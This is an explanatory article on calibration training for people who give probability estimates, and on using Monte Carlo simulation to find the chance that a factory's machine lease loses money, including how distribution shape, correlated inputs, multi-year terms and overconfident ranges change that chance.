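Much of the later training grew out of *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Participants made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. They learned a lot, but almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants gave appropriate probabilities on some tasks before any training.

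People who learn that fast may just be learning a simple correction. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a forum post by someone who attended Hubbard's training, describes a person who feels 80% sure, finds that such answers are right only 65% of the time, and starts to say 65% instead. This works as long as new questions resemble the old ones. On easier questions, where 80% would have been right, it would make the estimates worse.

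Hubbard's own records are much more favourable. Between 2001 and 2009 he trained over 200 people in half-day workshops, with up to five tests and instruction in between. By the end, 75% were calibrated, 10% had improved but were not yet calibrated, and 15% had not improved. The group's average levelled off below the ideal, which he attributes to the people who didn't improve. He says he never relied on those people for estimates in a real project. In 2014 he reported, using data from more than 900 trainees, that about 80% of people could become nearly perfectly calibrated. In 2024 he reported about the same share for more than 2,000 trainees.

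Hubbard sells this training, and his way of testing probably makes it look more effective than it is. He excused people from further tests once they showed good calibration, which gave everyone else several chances to pass. If 17 out of 20 counts as a pass, the overconfident estimator in the table has a 23% chance of passing one test but a 64% chance of passing at least one of four. Hubbard says he allowed for lucky scores, but an allowance that suits one test is too lenient for four. The group's average also rose, so repeated testing doesn't explain away the improvement, but it does make the 75% and 80% figures less certain than they look.

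Others have had weaker results with the same method. Dale Roenigk of the University of North Carolina gave the training to his students. They improved, but far fewer of them became calibrated. Hubbard suggests that the students had less motivation because nobody would use their estimates. He also says that trainers with poor results had left out some of the techniques, especially the equivalent bet. Either explanation could be right, but he offered both after the results were known. A trial that gave some groups the bet and others the rest of the course would provide better evidence.

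General-knowledge questions also seem very different from questions about a factory. Hubbard's main evidence that the skill carries over is a 1997 test with Giga Information Group, which sold research on information technology. He trained 16 of its analysts and then, in January, gave them 20 predictions about the industry to judge, such as whether Intel would release a 300 MHz Pentium by 1 June. Sixteen of the firm's clients, all chief information officers without the training, judged the same list. When the clients were 90% sure, they were right less than 60% of the time, and when they were 100% sure, they were right 67% of the time. The analysts were almost perfectly calibrated. They didn't get more predictions right than the clients, but they were more careful about when to express high confidence.

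Hubbard didn't assign people to training at random. The analysts he trained worked for a firm that sold predictions with odds attached, and they may already have been more careful than its clients. That is less likely given his report that, before training, the analysts were as badly calibrated on general-knowledge questions as the clients were on the predictions.

The clients' 58 answers with 90% confidence were also not fully independent. They concerned at most 20 events, so one surprise could make many of them wrong together. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that without feedback on outcomes, people should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard those events as independent. They doubt that training people to be calibrated is worthwhile, though they don't think the common finding of overconfidence is mistaken.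 Likewise, if all three savings from the lease depend on how well the machine runs, one bad machine could put them all outside their ranges even if the estimators were not overconfident.

The Giga predictions were also yes-or-no questions, while the factory needs ranges. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested analysts on both kinds of question. They bought Hubbard's online course, which takes three to four hours, for 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before and after the course, each analyst answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations and gave 20 ranges for city populations.

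The ranges improved a great deal, but the typical analyst's were still too narrow after the course. Kelly and Mandel's reported averages imply that fewer than half of the 90% ranges contained the truth before the course, and at most about three-quarters did afterwards. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts began underconfident and became more so. Analysts who improved more on one kind of question did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident without making them better at judging how much they knew. They note that the course material contains far more warnings about overconfidence than about underconfidence.

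This study had no untrained group for comparison, and a score on 20 true-or-false questions varies so much by luck that a real link between the two kinds of improvement could be hard to see. But the study is independent, and it tests the skill that the factory needs. A general push towards caution would still move the lease estimates in the right direction, because all four inputs are ranges and untrained people make ranges too narrow. It could do harm if the analyst also asked for the probability of a breakdown, because estimators may already be too cautious about questions of that kind.

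Other studies suggest that the kind of training matters. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more demanding training reduced overconfidence modestly and made the forecasts somewhat more accurate. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) also found less overconfidence after training, in forecasts of world events. But *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found no improvement in two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, that gave people feedback from a formula that scores their stated probabilities, so this kind of feedback alone seems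 not to be enough.

Kelly and Mandel point out that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are very well calibrated, and that all of them quickly learn whether they were right. A factory can provide similar feedback from its own records. The analyst could ask the production manager for 90% ranges for 20 past figures that she doesn't remember, such as output in a particular month or the maintenance bill for an old machine, and score them the same afternoon. These questions would be closer to the lease estimates than trivia such as Shakespeare's birthday. If only 12 of the 20 ranges contained the true figure, the analyst would have good reason to widen the manager's range for next year.

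### Combining several people's ranges

If several people at a factory know about output, each should give a range before hearing anyone else's, because the first number spoken anchors the rest. Suppose, for this comparison only, that the sales manager gives 21,000 to 41,000 units and the production manager gives 15,000 to 35,000. If both ranges describe normal distributions, three simple methods of combining them give quite different answers.

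| Method | Combined 90% range |
|---|---|
| Average the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds | 18,000 to 38,000 |
| Average the two distributions | 16,900 to 39,100 |
| Multiply the two distributions, as if they were independent evidence | 20,900 to 35,100 |

Averaging the bounds is easy, but the result doesn't reflect how much the managers disagree. If the sales manager had said 61,000 to 81,000, the combined range would still be 20,000 units wide and would not overlap either manager's range. Averaging the distributions treats the managers as equally likely to be the one to trust, so the combined range widens as they disagree more.

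Multiplying the distributions gives the narrowest range because it treats the two managers as independent sources of evidence. They almost certainly aren't independent, since both have seen the same order book and know the plan. If each is also overconfident, multiplying makes the overconfidence worse. Averaging the distributions is safer for the factory, though the range will tend to be slightly too wide if both managers are well calibrated.

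Hubbard's firm also combines yes-or-no forecasts from several people. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he describes three people who separately give a statement a 70% chance of being true, when about half of such statements are true. He says the combined probability is about 81%, because agreement between independent people is extra evidence. If the three were fully independent, it would be 93%, since a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying the three people's odds gives 343 to 27. The firm's method also adjusts for each person's record and for how closely their answers tend to agree, which may explain the lower figure. He says the combined forecasts are better calibrated than those of the best individual.

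Before combining the managers' ranges, the analyst should ask why they differ. The sales manager may know of a large order that the production manager hasn't heard about, in which case the production manager should revise her range. Or one of them may be counting units shipped and the other units made.

Asking the same person twice can also help. Hubbard says about 20% of the variation in experts' judgements comes from their own inconsistency, meaning that they would have given a different answer on another day. If the production manager gives 15,000 to 35,000 on Monday and 19,000 to 30,000 a week later, without looking at her first answer, the analyst learns that neither range is as firm as it seemed.

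## Simulating the lease and finding the chance of a loss

Once each input has a range, the factory can work out how likely the lease is to lose money, usually with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer generates thousands of possible years. For each year, it picks a random value for every input, with likelier values picked more often, and calculates the savings. The chance of loss is the share of years with savings below the $400,000 payment.

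Hubbard traces the idea to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who used random sampling in the 1930s to work out how neutrons behave. Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann and Nicholas Metropolis later ran such calculations on computers for nuclear weapons research. Ulam named the method after the gambling resort of Monte Carlo, in honour of an uncle who gambled.

Analysts often run a simulation last, after simpler calculations. Chapman and Rushing (2008), in *Users Manual for Version 4.0 of the Cost-Effectiveness Tool*, describe US government software for choosing ways to protect buildings. The software first uses best guesses, then varies selected inputs, and finally runs a simulation to measure the financial risk. The factory has already done the first two steps for its lease.

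The risk in the lease comes entirely from the ranges for savings and output. Some managers treat risk as separate from the benefits they are unsure about. The chief information officer of a Chicago investment firm told Hubbard that she could measure risk well but had no idea how to measure benefits. Her staff "just pick a number" for the benefits. The uncertainty in that number was probably the largest risk in her projects, but her risk analysis left it out.

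### Turning a range into a distribution

The mean and standard deviation determine a normal distribution. The mean is the midpoint of the 90% range. According to NIST, the US standards institute, 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The 90% range is therefore 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations wide, and dividing its width by 3.29 gives the standard deviation.

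| Input | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance savings | $15 | $3.04 |
| Labour savings | $3 | $3.04 |
| Raw materials savings | $6 | $1.82 |
| Output | 25,000 units | 6,079 units |

The divisor depends on what the range means. Zeller and Stanko divide by six because they treat their bounds as extremes. Dividing the factory's 90% ranges by six would shrink every standard deviation by almost half and lower the calculated chance of a loss from 14% to about 2%. Asking what an estimator meant by a range before putting it into a spreadsheet can prevent this error.

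The normal distribution is an assumption, and other distributions suit some quantities better. NIST tells its scientists to assume that a quoted range comes from a normal distribution unless something indicates otherwise.

### Drawing values and counting losses

The simulation itself has four steps.

1. Draw one random value for each of the four inputs.
2. Add the three savings per unit and multiply the total by output.
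3. Repeat until there are 10,000 results.
4. Count the results below $400,000 and divide by 10,000.

In a spreadsheet, each run takes up one row. Hubbard's formula for maintenance savings is

`=norminv(rand(), 15, (20-10)/3.29)`

The function rand() produces a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Norminv treats that number as a probability and returns the amount that the saving has that probability of falling below. A random number of 0.05 gives $10, 0.5 gives $15 and 0.95 gives $20. Although the random numbers are spread evenly, the savings cluster around $15. The tenth of random numbers between 0.45 and 0.55 give savings from $14.62 to $15.38, while the tenth between 0.05 and 0.15 give savings over a wider range, from $10 to $11.85. The same method works for any distribution with a known cumulative curve, as Vose Software's *What is Monte Carlo simulation?* explains.

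The other three inputs use the same formula with their own means and ranges. Each needs its own rand(), because sharing one would make all four inputs high or low together. The width for labour savings is 8 − (−2) = 10, and it is easy to type 8 − 2 by mistake.

Two of the rows that Hubbard prints show how the calculation goes.

| | Row 1 | Row 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance savings | $9.27 | $11.86 |
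| Labour savings | $4.30 | $3.17 |
| Raw materials savings | $7.79 | $5.89 |
| Total savings per unit | $21.36 | $20.92 |
| Output | 23,955 units | 17,121 units |
| Annual savings | $511,716 | $358,166 |
| Net saving | $111,716 | −$41,834 |

(Multiplying the figures shown gives slightly different totals, because the spreadsheet keeps more decimal places.)

In row 1, maintenance savings are below the $10 lower bound, as they should be in about 5% of rows, but the lease still makes money. In row 6, every input is inside its range, but the lease loses money. At that row's output, the factory must save $23.36 a unit to break even, and it saves only $20.92. Savings at their midpoint of $24 a unit would have been enough.

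The whole simulation also fits in a few lines of Python.

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng()
n = 10_000

def draw(low, high):
    return rng.normal((low + high) / 2, (high - low) / 3.29, n)

per_unit = draw(10, 20) + draw(-2, 8) + draw(3, 9)
net = per_unit * draw(15_000, 35_000) - 400_000

print((net < 0).mean())          # chance of loss
print((net < -100_000).mean())   # chance of losing over $100,000
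```

Hubbard reports that about 14% of his results were below $400,000, so the lease has about a 14% chance of losing money. He puts the chance of losing more than $100,000 at 3.5%. A direct calculation from the same inputs gives 14.1% and 4.1%. It also gives a standard deviation of $189,000 for the annual savings and an average loss of $75,000 in years with a loss.

The average net saving from the lease is $200,000, and this is the figure to weigh against the 14% chance of a loss when deciding whether that risk is acceptable. Hubbard (2010) describes the average result as about $600,000 in "net benefits", which could mislead readers because that is the average saving before the factory pays for the lease.

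### Why multiplication makes the problem harder

The factory could do part of this work without a simulation. The earlier shortcut for adding ranges gave total savings of $24 a unit, plus or minus $7.68. The shortcut works because the squares of the standard deviations add up when quantities are independent, and because a sum of independent normal quantities is also normal. The standard deviation of the total is $7.68 ÷ 1.645 = $4.67. Adding all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds gives a range of $11 to $37, which has a 99.5% chance of containing the total.

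Multiplying by output is different. There is still a formula for the standard deviation of the product of two independent quantities. If savings per unit have mean m and standard deviation s, and output has mean M and standard deviation S, then

standard deviation of annual savings = √(m²S² + M²s² + s²S²)

For the lease, the standard deviation is $189,000. But the product of two normal quantities is not normal, so the standard deviation alone doesn't give the chance of loss. A bell curve with this standard deviation and a mean of $600,000 gives a 14.5% chance of loss, which is close to the correct figure. But it overstates the chance of larger losses. It gives 5.6% for a loss of more than $100,000, when the correct figure is 4.1%, and 1.7% for a loss of more than $200,000, when the correct figure is 0.6%.

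The bell curve overstates the chance of a large loss because actual results are more spread out in good years than in bad ones. If savings per unit are $5 lower than expected at 15,000 units, the factory saves $75,000 less than expected, but if they are $5 higher at 35,000 units, it saves $175,000 more.

Laboratories have the same problem when they combine uncertain readings in a formula. JCGM's *Supplement 1 to the GUM* (2008), an international guide to expressing uncertainty in measurement, recommends simulation when the formula is too far from linear or the result is clearly not bell-shaped. If it isn't obvious whether the simpler method is good enough, the guide recommends using both methods and comparing the results. For the lease, the comparison would show that the bell curve is accurate enough for the chance of any loss but not for the chance of a big one.

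Hubbard says he simulates because adding and multiplying different distributions usually leads to a problem with no exact solution. That is true of most business cases, but the lease is simple enough to solve by numerical integration. The three savings per unit combine into one normally distributed quantity, so the only uncertain quantities left are the combined savings per unit and the output. For any given output, the analyst can divide $400,000 by that output to find the savings per unit needed to break even, then look up the chance of falling short.

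| Output | Savings needed to break even | Chance of a loss at that output |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 units | $26.67 a unit | 72% |
| 20,000 units | $20.00 a unit | 20% |
| 25,000 units | $16.00 a unit | 4% |
| 30,000 units | $13.33 a unit | 1% |
| 35,000 units | $11.43 a unit | 0.4% |

Averaging these chances over all possible outputs, weighted by each output's probability, gives 14.1%. The calculation fits in a spreadsheet with a few dozen rows and has no random error.

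Simulation becomes the better choice as the model grows. If the factory adds several years of uncertain demand, customers who may leave, and breakdowns that hold up other machines, each addition makes the integration much harder but usually needs only another column or two in a simulation. An analyst who starts with the simple lease can check the spreadsheet against the exact 14.1% before adding anything to it.

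### Reading the results

A list of 10,000 net savings is not much use until someone sorts or groups it. A histogram groups the results into intervals and uses bars to show how many fall in each. A typical run for the lease would give roughly these numbers.

| Annual savings | Results out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Below $200,000 | 60 |
| $200,000 to $300,000 | 340 |
| $300,000 to $400,000 | 1,000 |
| $400,000 to $500,000 | 1,760 |
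| $500,000 to $600,000 | 2,120 |
| $600,000 to $700,000 | 1,910 |
| $700,000 to $800,000 | 1,350 |
| $800,000 to $900,000 | 790 |
| $900,000 to $1,000,000 | 390 |
| Above $1,000,000 | 270 |

The first three rows are the losses, and they add up to the 14%. The height of a bar means little by itself, because it depends on the width of the interval. With intervals of $50,000, each bar would be about half as tall.

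Zeller and colleagues write that the tallest part of the histogram marks the single estimate from a traditional analysis, which is true of a symmetrical distribution like the one they show but not quite true of the lease. The lease's tallest bar is just below $600,000, and about 53% of the results are also below $600,000, because a few very good years pull the average up. A manager who signs many such leases can expect to average $200,000 a year on each, with slightly more than half of them earning less than that.

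To judge the risk of a loss, it is easier to use a curve that shows the probability of losing more than any given amount. The horizontal axis shows the amount, and the height of the curve shows the probability.

| Loss | Chance of losing more |
|---|---|
| $0 | 14.1% |
| $50,000 | 8.0% |
| $100,000 | 4.1% |
| $150,000 | 1.7% |
| $200,000 | 0.6% |

The curve starts at the chance of a loss and never rises. The chance of a loss between two amounts is the difference between the curve's heights at those amounts, so a loss of between $50,000 and $100,000 has a chance of about 4%. If the factory has $100,000 in reserve, it has about a 4% chance of needing more.

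The curve also makes up for a weakness in the chance of a loss, which treats all losses alike. In the last of Hubbard's 10,000 rows, the savings are $398,658. That row counts toward the 14% chance of a loss, although the factory would lose only $1,342.

Sorting the results also gives a 90% range for the net saving. The 500th result from the bottom and the 500th from the top will be close to −$86,000 and $532,000. This range is much narrower than the one from the worst case to the best, −$235,000 to $895,000.

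### How many runs are enough

The 10,000 results are a sample, and another 10,000 would give a slightly different percentage. The percentage changes whenever the spreadsheet recalculates, because rand() picks new numbers each time. This randomness comes from the method rather than the underlying problem, since, as JCGM points out, the formula and the input distributions already determine the answer.

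Counting losses is like counting heads from a biased coin, so the same statistics apply. If the true chance is p and there are n runs, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a chance of 14%, that is 0.7 percentage points either way with 10,000 runs and 2.2 points with 1,000. Because of the square root, ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs.

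*Selecting the Sample Size*, a guide from the makers of the modelling program Analytica, rearranges the formula to give the number of runs needed for a given precision. Estimating the lease's chance of loss to within one percentage point takes about 4,600 runs. A 50% chance would need the most runs, about 10,000.

Rare events need more runs than this suggests, because the error relative to the probability is usually what matters. With 1,000 runs, only about 41 rows would show a loss of more than $100,000, and the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 3% to 5%. Charts need fewer runs. Vose Software's *How many Monte Carlo samples are enough?* suggests 1,000 to 2,000 for a stable histogram but only 200 to 400 for a cumulative curve, which is another reason to prefer the curve of losses.

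Hubbard's 3.5% is a little low by this standard. With 10,000 runs, an estimate of a 4.1% chance should be within about 0.4 points, but his is off by about 0.6. Luck would produce a figure that low less than 1% of the time. He may have used fewer runs, which would make a gap of that size ordinary. The gap makes no practical difference to the lease, but it shows why a result should be reported with its number of runs. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviewed published simulation studies and found that only four of the 87 that reported their number of runs gave a reason for it.

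For laboratory measurements, JCGM suggests that a million runs will often be enough. Even in 2008, a personal computer could do that many in a few seconds for a simple formula. A million runs would estimate the factory's chance of a loss to within 0.07 percentage points, but that precision is of very little use because the inputs are much less precise.

If the analyst forgot the $40,000 for delivery, training and returning the machine, the fixed cost is really $440,000 and the chance of a loss is about 20%. Running the original spreadsheet a million times would still consistently give 14.1%, so the result would give no reason to suspect a mistake. More runs would not reveal a range that is too narrow either. Hubbard surveyed professional modelers and found that most used some estimates based on judgement, and about a third used mostly such estimates. Hardly any had heard of calibrating the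 people who supplied the numbers.

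## How shapes, dependence and overconfidence change the answer

The 14.1% chance of loss depends on the ranges and on the assumptions that every input has a normal distribution, that the inputs are independent, and that the estimators are calibrated. The factory can test each assumption by changing it and recalculating to see how much the result changes. Hubbard published results only for the simplest version of the lease, so the other figures here are new calculations from his inputs.

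### The shape of each range

A uniform distribution makes every value between two limits equally likely and rules out anything beyond them. It suits a quantity with real limits and no favoured value, such as the day of the year a customer might leave. If the factory's four ranges were all hard limits with uniform distributions, the chance of loss would be 13.4%, barely different from before.

Uniform and normal distributions with the same bounds have nearly the same spread, despite their different shapes. The uniform distribution puts more weight near the bounds, which increases the spread, but none outside them, which reduces it. Its standard deviation is the width of the range divided by 3.46, compared with 3.29 for the normal. The shape has more effect on the chance of a large loss. Switching from normal to uniform distributions lowers the chance of losing more than $100,000 from 4.1%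 to 2.1%, and no loss can exceed the worst case of $235,000. A factory that can absorb a small loss but not a large one therefore has more reason to care about the shape.

The triangular distribution has a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, with straight lines between them. It is common in finance and insurance, and Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, credit the simulation program @Risk with making it popular. It suits an expert who can name the lowest possible, highest possible and most likely values. The factory's estimators instead gave 90% ranges. If an analyst used the ends of those ranges as the minimum and maximum, the calculated chance of loss would be only about 4.5%. The minimum and maximum must lie farther out, so that 5% of the triangle's area falls beyond each end of the range. For maintenance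 savings, they would be $7.69 and $22.31. With all four triangles corrected this way, the chance of loss is 14.2%, almost the same as with normal distributions.

A quantity is lognormally distributed if its logarithm is normally distributed. It can't be negative, and its distribution has a long tail of high values. This shape suits quantities that grow or shrink by percentages, such as the size of a market, and costs that are usually moderate but occasionally enormous, such as repairs. If output is lognormal with the same 90% range, the chance of loss rises to 17.9%.

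The chance of loss rises because the middle of the lognormal distribution is lower. With bounds of 15,000 and 35,000, output has even odds of falling below √(15,000 × 35,000), or about 22,900 units, and its average is about 23,700. The average net saving drops from $200,000 to $168,000. The long tail doesn't add to the chance of loss, since very high output is good for the factory. A normal distribution with the same average and spread as this lognormal one would give a slightly higher chance of loss, nearly 19%.

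The analyst can therefore learn more by asking another question than by studying charts of distributions. What output does the production manager think has even odds of being exceeded? If she says 25,000, the normal distribution fits. If she says 23,000, it doesn't, and the analyst needs a distribution that passes through all three of her numbers. Keelin (2016) designed a family of distributions for this, called the metalog. The simplest version that can lean to one side is

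value = a₁ + a₂ × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + a₃ × (p − 0.5) × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the probability of falling below the value. Each number from the manager gives one equation, and three equations are enough to find the three constants. With 15,000 at p = 0.05, 23,000 at p = 0.5 and 35,000 at p = 0.95, they are a₁ = 23,000, a₂ = 3,396 and a₃ = 1,509. To simulate output, the analyst puts a fresh rand() in place of p. The chance of loss is then about 17%.

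Three points are enough for the lease, but longer versions of the formula can match more than a dozen, and others keep the curve within a lower limit, an upper limit or both. Perepolkin and colleagues warn that some sets of points have no valid metalog, because the fitted curve would turn back on itself, so the analyst has to check the result.

### Events that happen or don't

A smooth curve is a poor description of something that either happens or doesn't. Hubbard extends the example with a 10% chance that the factory loses a major customer who takes 1,000 units a month. The loss could come at any time of the year, so it could cost the factory anything from nothing to 12,000 units. The simulation needs two more columns. One holds a yes-or-no distribution, which is 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise:

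`=if(rand()<0.1,1,0)`

The other holds the number of months remaining when the customer leaves, `=12*rand()`, a uniform distribution. Output becomes

output = normal output − 1,000 × (customer lost × months remaining)

The chance of loss rises from 14.1% to 16.8%. It is still 14.1% in the nine years out of ten when the customer stays, but in the tenth the lease loses money about 40% of the time. The possibility of losing the customer lowers average output by only 600 units, which reduces average savings by $14,400. An analyst who just subtracted 600 units from the midpoint for output would get a chance of loss of about 16%, which is close. This shortcut is less accurate for rarer and larger events. A fire with a 1% chance of stopping production for the year would reduce average output by only 250 units, but if it happened the factory would lose the whole $400,000.

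Modeling the loss of the largest customer as a separate event could count it twice. The production manager widened her range for output partly because she imagined that customer leaving, so some of the risk is already in the 14.1%. Before the analyst adds the event, the production manager should give a new range for a year in which the customer stays. The low end of that range would probably be higher, and the true effect of adding the event would be smaller than 2.7 percentage points.

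### Savings that rise and fall together

The three savings per unit all depend on how well the machine runs. A machine that keeps jamming needs more maintenance, takes up more of the operators' time and spoils more material. The savings are therefore probably not independent, and when one is poor, the others are less likely to be good.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals the average product of their distances from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Independent quantities have a correlation of zero. If maintenance and labour savings have a correlation of 0.5, and maintenance savings turn out one standard deviation above their midpoint, the best estimate of labour savings rises by half their standard deviation, from $3 to about $4.52.

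The shortcut for adding ranges needs an extra term for each correlated pair, equal to twice the correlation times the product of the two distances from midpoint to bound. With a correlation of 0.5 between maintenance and labour savings, the sum of squares rises from 59 to 59 + 2 × 0.5 × 5 × 5 = 84. Its square root is 9.17, so the 90% range for total savings per unit widens from $16.32–$31.68 to $14.83–$33.17, and the chance of loss becomes 16.3%. If all three pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the range is $13.32–$34.68 and the chance of loss is 18.6%. The average net saving stays at $200,000 in both cases.

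Hubbard has two remedies for this. The first is to draw correlated random numbers. For two normal inputs, draw two independent values, z₁ and z₂, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

maintenance savings = 15 + 3.04 × z₁

labour savings = 3 + 3.04 × (0.5 × z₁ + 0.866 × z₂)

The 0.5 is the correlation, and 0.866 is √(1 − 0.5²), which keeps the standard deviation of labour savings at $3.04.

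Mixing values like this distorts the shape of most other distributions. The usual solution, from Iman and Conover (1982), *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables*, changes only which values appear together, so each distribution keeps its shape.

1. Draw a column of values for each input, as if they were independent.
2. Make a second table of the same size, filled with random numbers that have the desired correlations.
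3. Sort each input's column into the same order as the matching column of the second table, so that its largest value is in the row with the largest random number, and so on down.

The method leaves each input's values unchanged, so its distribution stays the same. It controls rank correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of their sizes and so is less sensitive to a few extreme draws. Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, an earlier account of the method, tested how closely it matches a target correlation. For a target of 0.75, they got an average of 0.724 with 15 rows and 0.743 with 100. In a model of a nuclear waste site with 15 inputs, the largest error among the 105 pairs of inputs was 0.036. Henke (2021), in *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, points out that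 it helps to be able to correlate inputs without relying on the features of a particular program.

The correlations an analyst chooses must be consistent with one another. For example, if maintenance savings have a correlation of 0.9 with both labour and materials savings, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. Early versions of @Risk did not check for consistency and could produce nonsense.

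The second remedy is to model the shared cause. Let m stand for how well the machine runs, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and draw it once per row. Each saving is then

midpoint + standard deviation × (0.707 × m + 0.707 × e)

where e is a separate draw for each saving, covering everything else that affects it. Half of the variance in each saving now comes from the machine, each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of loss is again 18.6%.

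The two remedies give the same answer here, but the second makes it easier to explain where the 0.5 came from and needs only one extra column in the lease calculation. Managers can probably say what would happen to maintenance, labour and materials if the machine were out of action one day in ten, but few could say whether two savings have a correlation of 0.3 or 0.6. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, agree that some analysts prefer this approach but warn that it can become too complicated. For example, to estimate the risk that an exploding rocket at Cape Canaveral sets fire to the Everglades, explaining every connection between the sizes of the fragments, the wind, the humidity and the season would require a model of the explosion and a meteorologist.

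Output and savings per unit may also be related. Suppose part of the maintenance saving is a fixed sum, such as the price of a service contract that the factory can cancel. The more units the factory makes, the smaller that saving is per unit, so the correlation is negative. The chance of loss drops to about 8% if the correlation between output and total savings per unit is −0.5, and rises to nearly 18% if it is +0.5. The average net saving is also higher in the riskier case, at $214,000 compared with $186,000. This link has a bigger effect than a correlation of 0.5 between maintenance and labour savings, and it is easier to overlook because different people usually estimate output and savings.

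### When nobody knows how the inputs are related

Ferson and colleagues think analysts assume independence far too readily. They say that without evidence, the assumption "amounts to wishful thinking", and that the default should be to assume nothing about dependence. They reanalyse a standard engineering example, a pressure tank that could burst if several switches and relays fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a rupture is about 35 in a million each time the tank is used. With no assumption about how the failures are related, the chance could be from 30 to 140 in a million.

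One quick test is to use the same rand() for every input, so that they are all high or all low together. For the three savings alone, this gives a range of $11 to $37 a unit, the same as adding up the bounds, and a chance of loss of about 22%. If output shares the random number too, the chance of loss is 26% and the chance of losing more than $100,000 is 15%, almost four times the original figure. (For inputs that reduce the net saving, such as an uncertain repair bill, the analyst would use 1 minus the random number.)

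Dependence can raise the chance of loss further than this. If the three savings are again independent of each other, and only the link between total savings per unit and output is unknown, varying the correlation between those two from −1 to 1 moves the chance of loss from about 1.5% to 20%. The true upper limit is much higher. If output is above 20,600 units and savings are above $19.42 a unit, the lease pays, because the product of those figures is $400,000. A loss therefore requires at least one of them to fall short. Output has a 23.5% chance of falling short and savings have a 16.3% chance, so the chance of loss can't exceed the sum, about 40%, whatever the relationship. Similar reasoning puts the lower limit at about 0.7%.

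Reaching 40% would take a peculiar pattern, in which low output and low savings almost never coincide but either one is enough to cause a loss. Correlation can't reveal such patterns because it summarises the relationship in one number. Ferson and colleagues show this with two whole numbers between 1 and 25, each value equally likely. They draw ten relationships between the numbers, all with a correlation of about zero, yet the chance that the total is below 14 varies from zero to almost 30%.

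For the lease, a range of 0.7% to 40% is valid but too wide to be much help. Assuming nothing about dependence seems too strict, because the factory knows something about how its machine, staff and orders affect each other. The limits are most useful when both fall on the same side of what the factory can accept, because dependence then can't change the decision. When they don't, as here, identifying the likely shared causes is a better use of the analyst's time than defending independence or abandoning it altogether.

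### Leases that last several years

Suppose the factory signs for three years at $400,000 a year, with the same ranges and no discounting. The simplest way to extend the spreadsheet is to copy the columns twice, which gives each year fresh random values. The chance that the lease loses money over the three years then falls to about 3%, because better years usually offset a bad one. If the analyst instead draws each input once and uses it for all three years, the chance of loss stays at 14.1%. A poor draw then repeats every year, so the average loss among losing leases is $225,000, compared with $75,000 for a one-year lease.

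The right method depends on why the factory is uncertain. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, separate inherent randomness from ignorance of something that is already fixed. For example, next year's highest water level at a flood barrier is random, while the level the barrier can withstand is fixed but not known exactly. A simulation of many years should draw a new water level each year but keep the same barrier strength throughout.

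The savings per unit are mostly like the strength of the barrier. The factory doesn't know how much labour the machine will need, but the amount is unlikely to change much from year to year. If the machine adds $2 a unit to labour costs in the first year, it will probably do so in the second. Drawing a new value every year would treat one year's savings as unrelated to the next.

Output may carry over only partly from one year to the next, since orders vary but a lost customer may stay lost. If the analyst draws the savings once and output afresh each year, the chance of loss over three years is about 7%. A longer lease reduces this chance further, but never below about 4%, the chance that the savings total less than $16 a unit. A machine with savings that low loses money at an average output of 25,000 units a year, however long the factory keeps it.

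So three one-year leases are worth more to the factory than one three-year lease at the same price, because after the first year it will know roughly what the machine saves and can decline to renew. If each year's savings were independent of the others, the factory would learn nothing useful from the first year.

### Ranges that are too narrow

So far the ranges have stayed the same. Untrained people usually give ranges that are too narrow, which affects the lease decision more than any choice of shape.

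Suppose the factory's 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. In a normal distribution, 60% of values lie within 0.84 standard deviations of the mean. Each bound is therefore 0.84 standard deviations from the midpoint, rather than the 1.645 the analyst assumed, so every standard deviation should be almost twice as large. The corrected 90% range is about 5,500 to 44,500 units for output and about $5 to $25 for maintenance savings. With these ranges, the chance of a loss is about a third.

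| Share of stated 90% ranges that contain the truth | Chance of loss | Chance of losing over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 4% |
| 75% | 25% | 13% |
| 60% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 39% | 30% |

All of these rates are plausible. Kelly and Mandel's intelligence analysts reached at most about 75% after training, and the LessWrong summary of Hubbard mentions studies in which the figure was 50%. As the rate falls, the chance of a large loss grows fastest. At 60%, the chance of losing more than $100,000 is over five times what the factory estimated.

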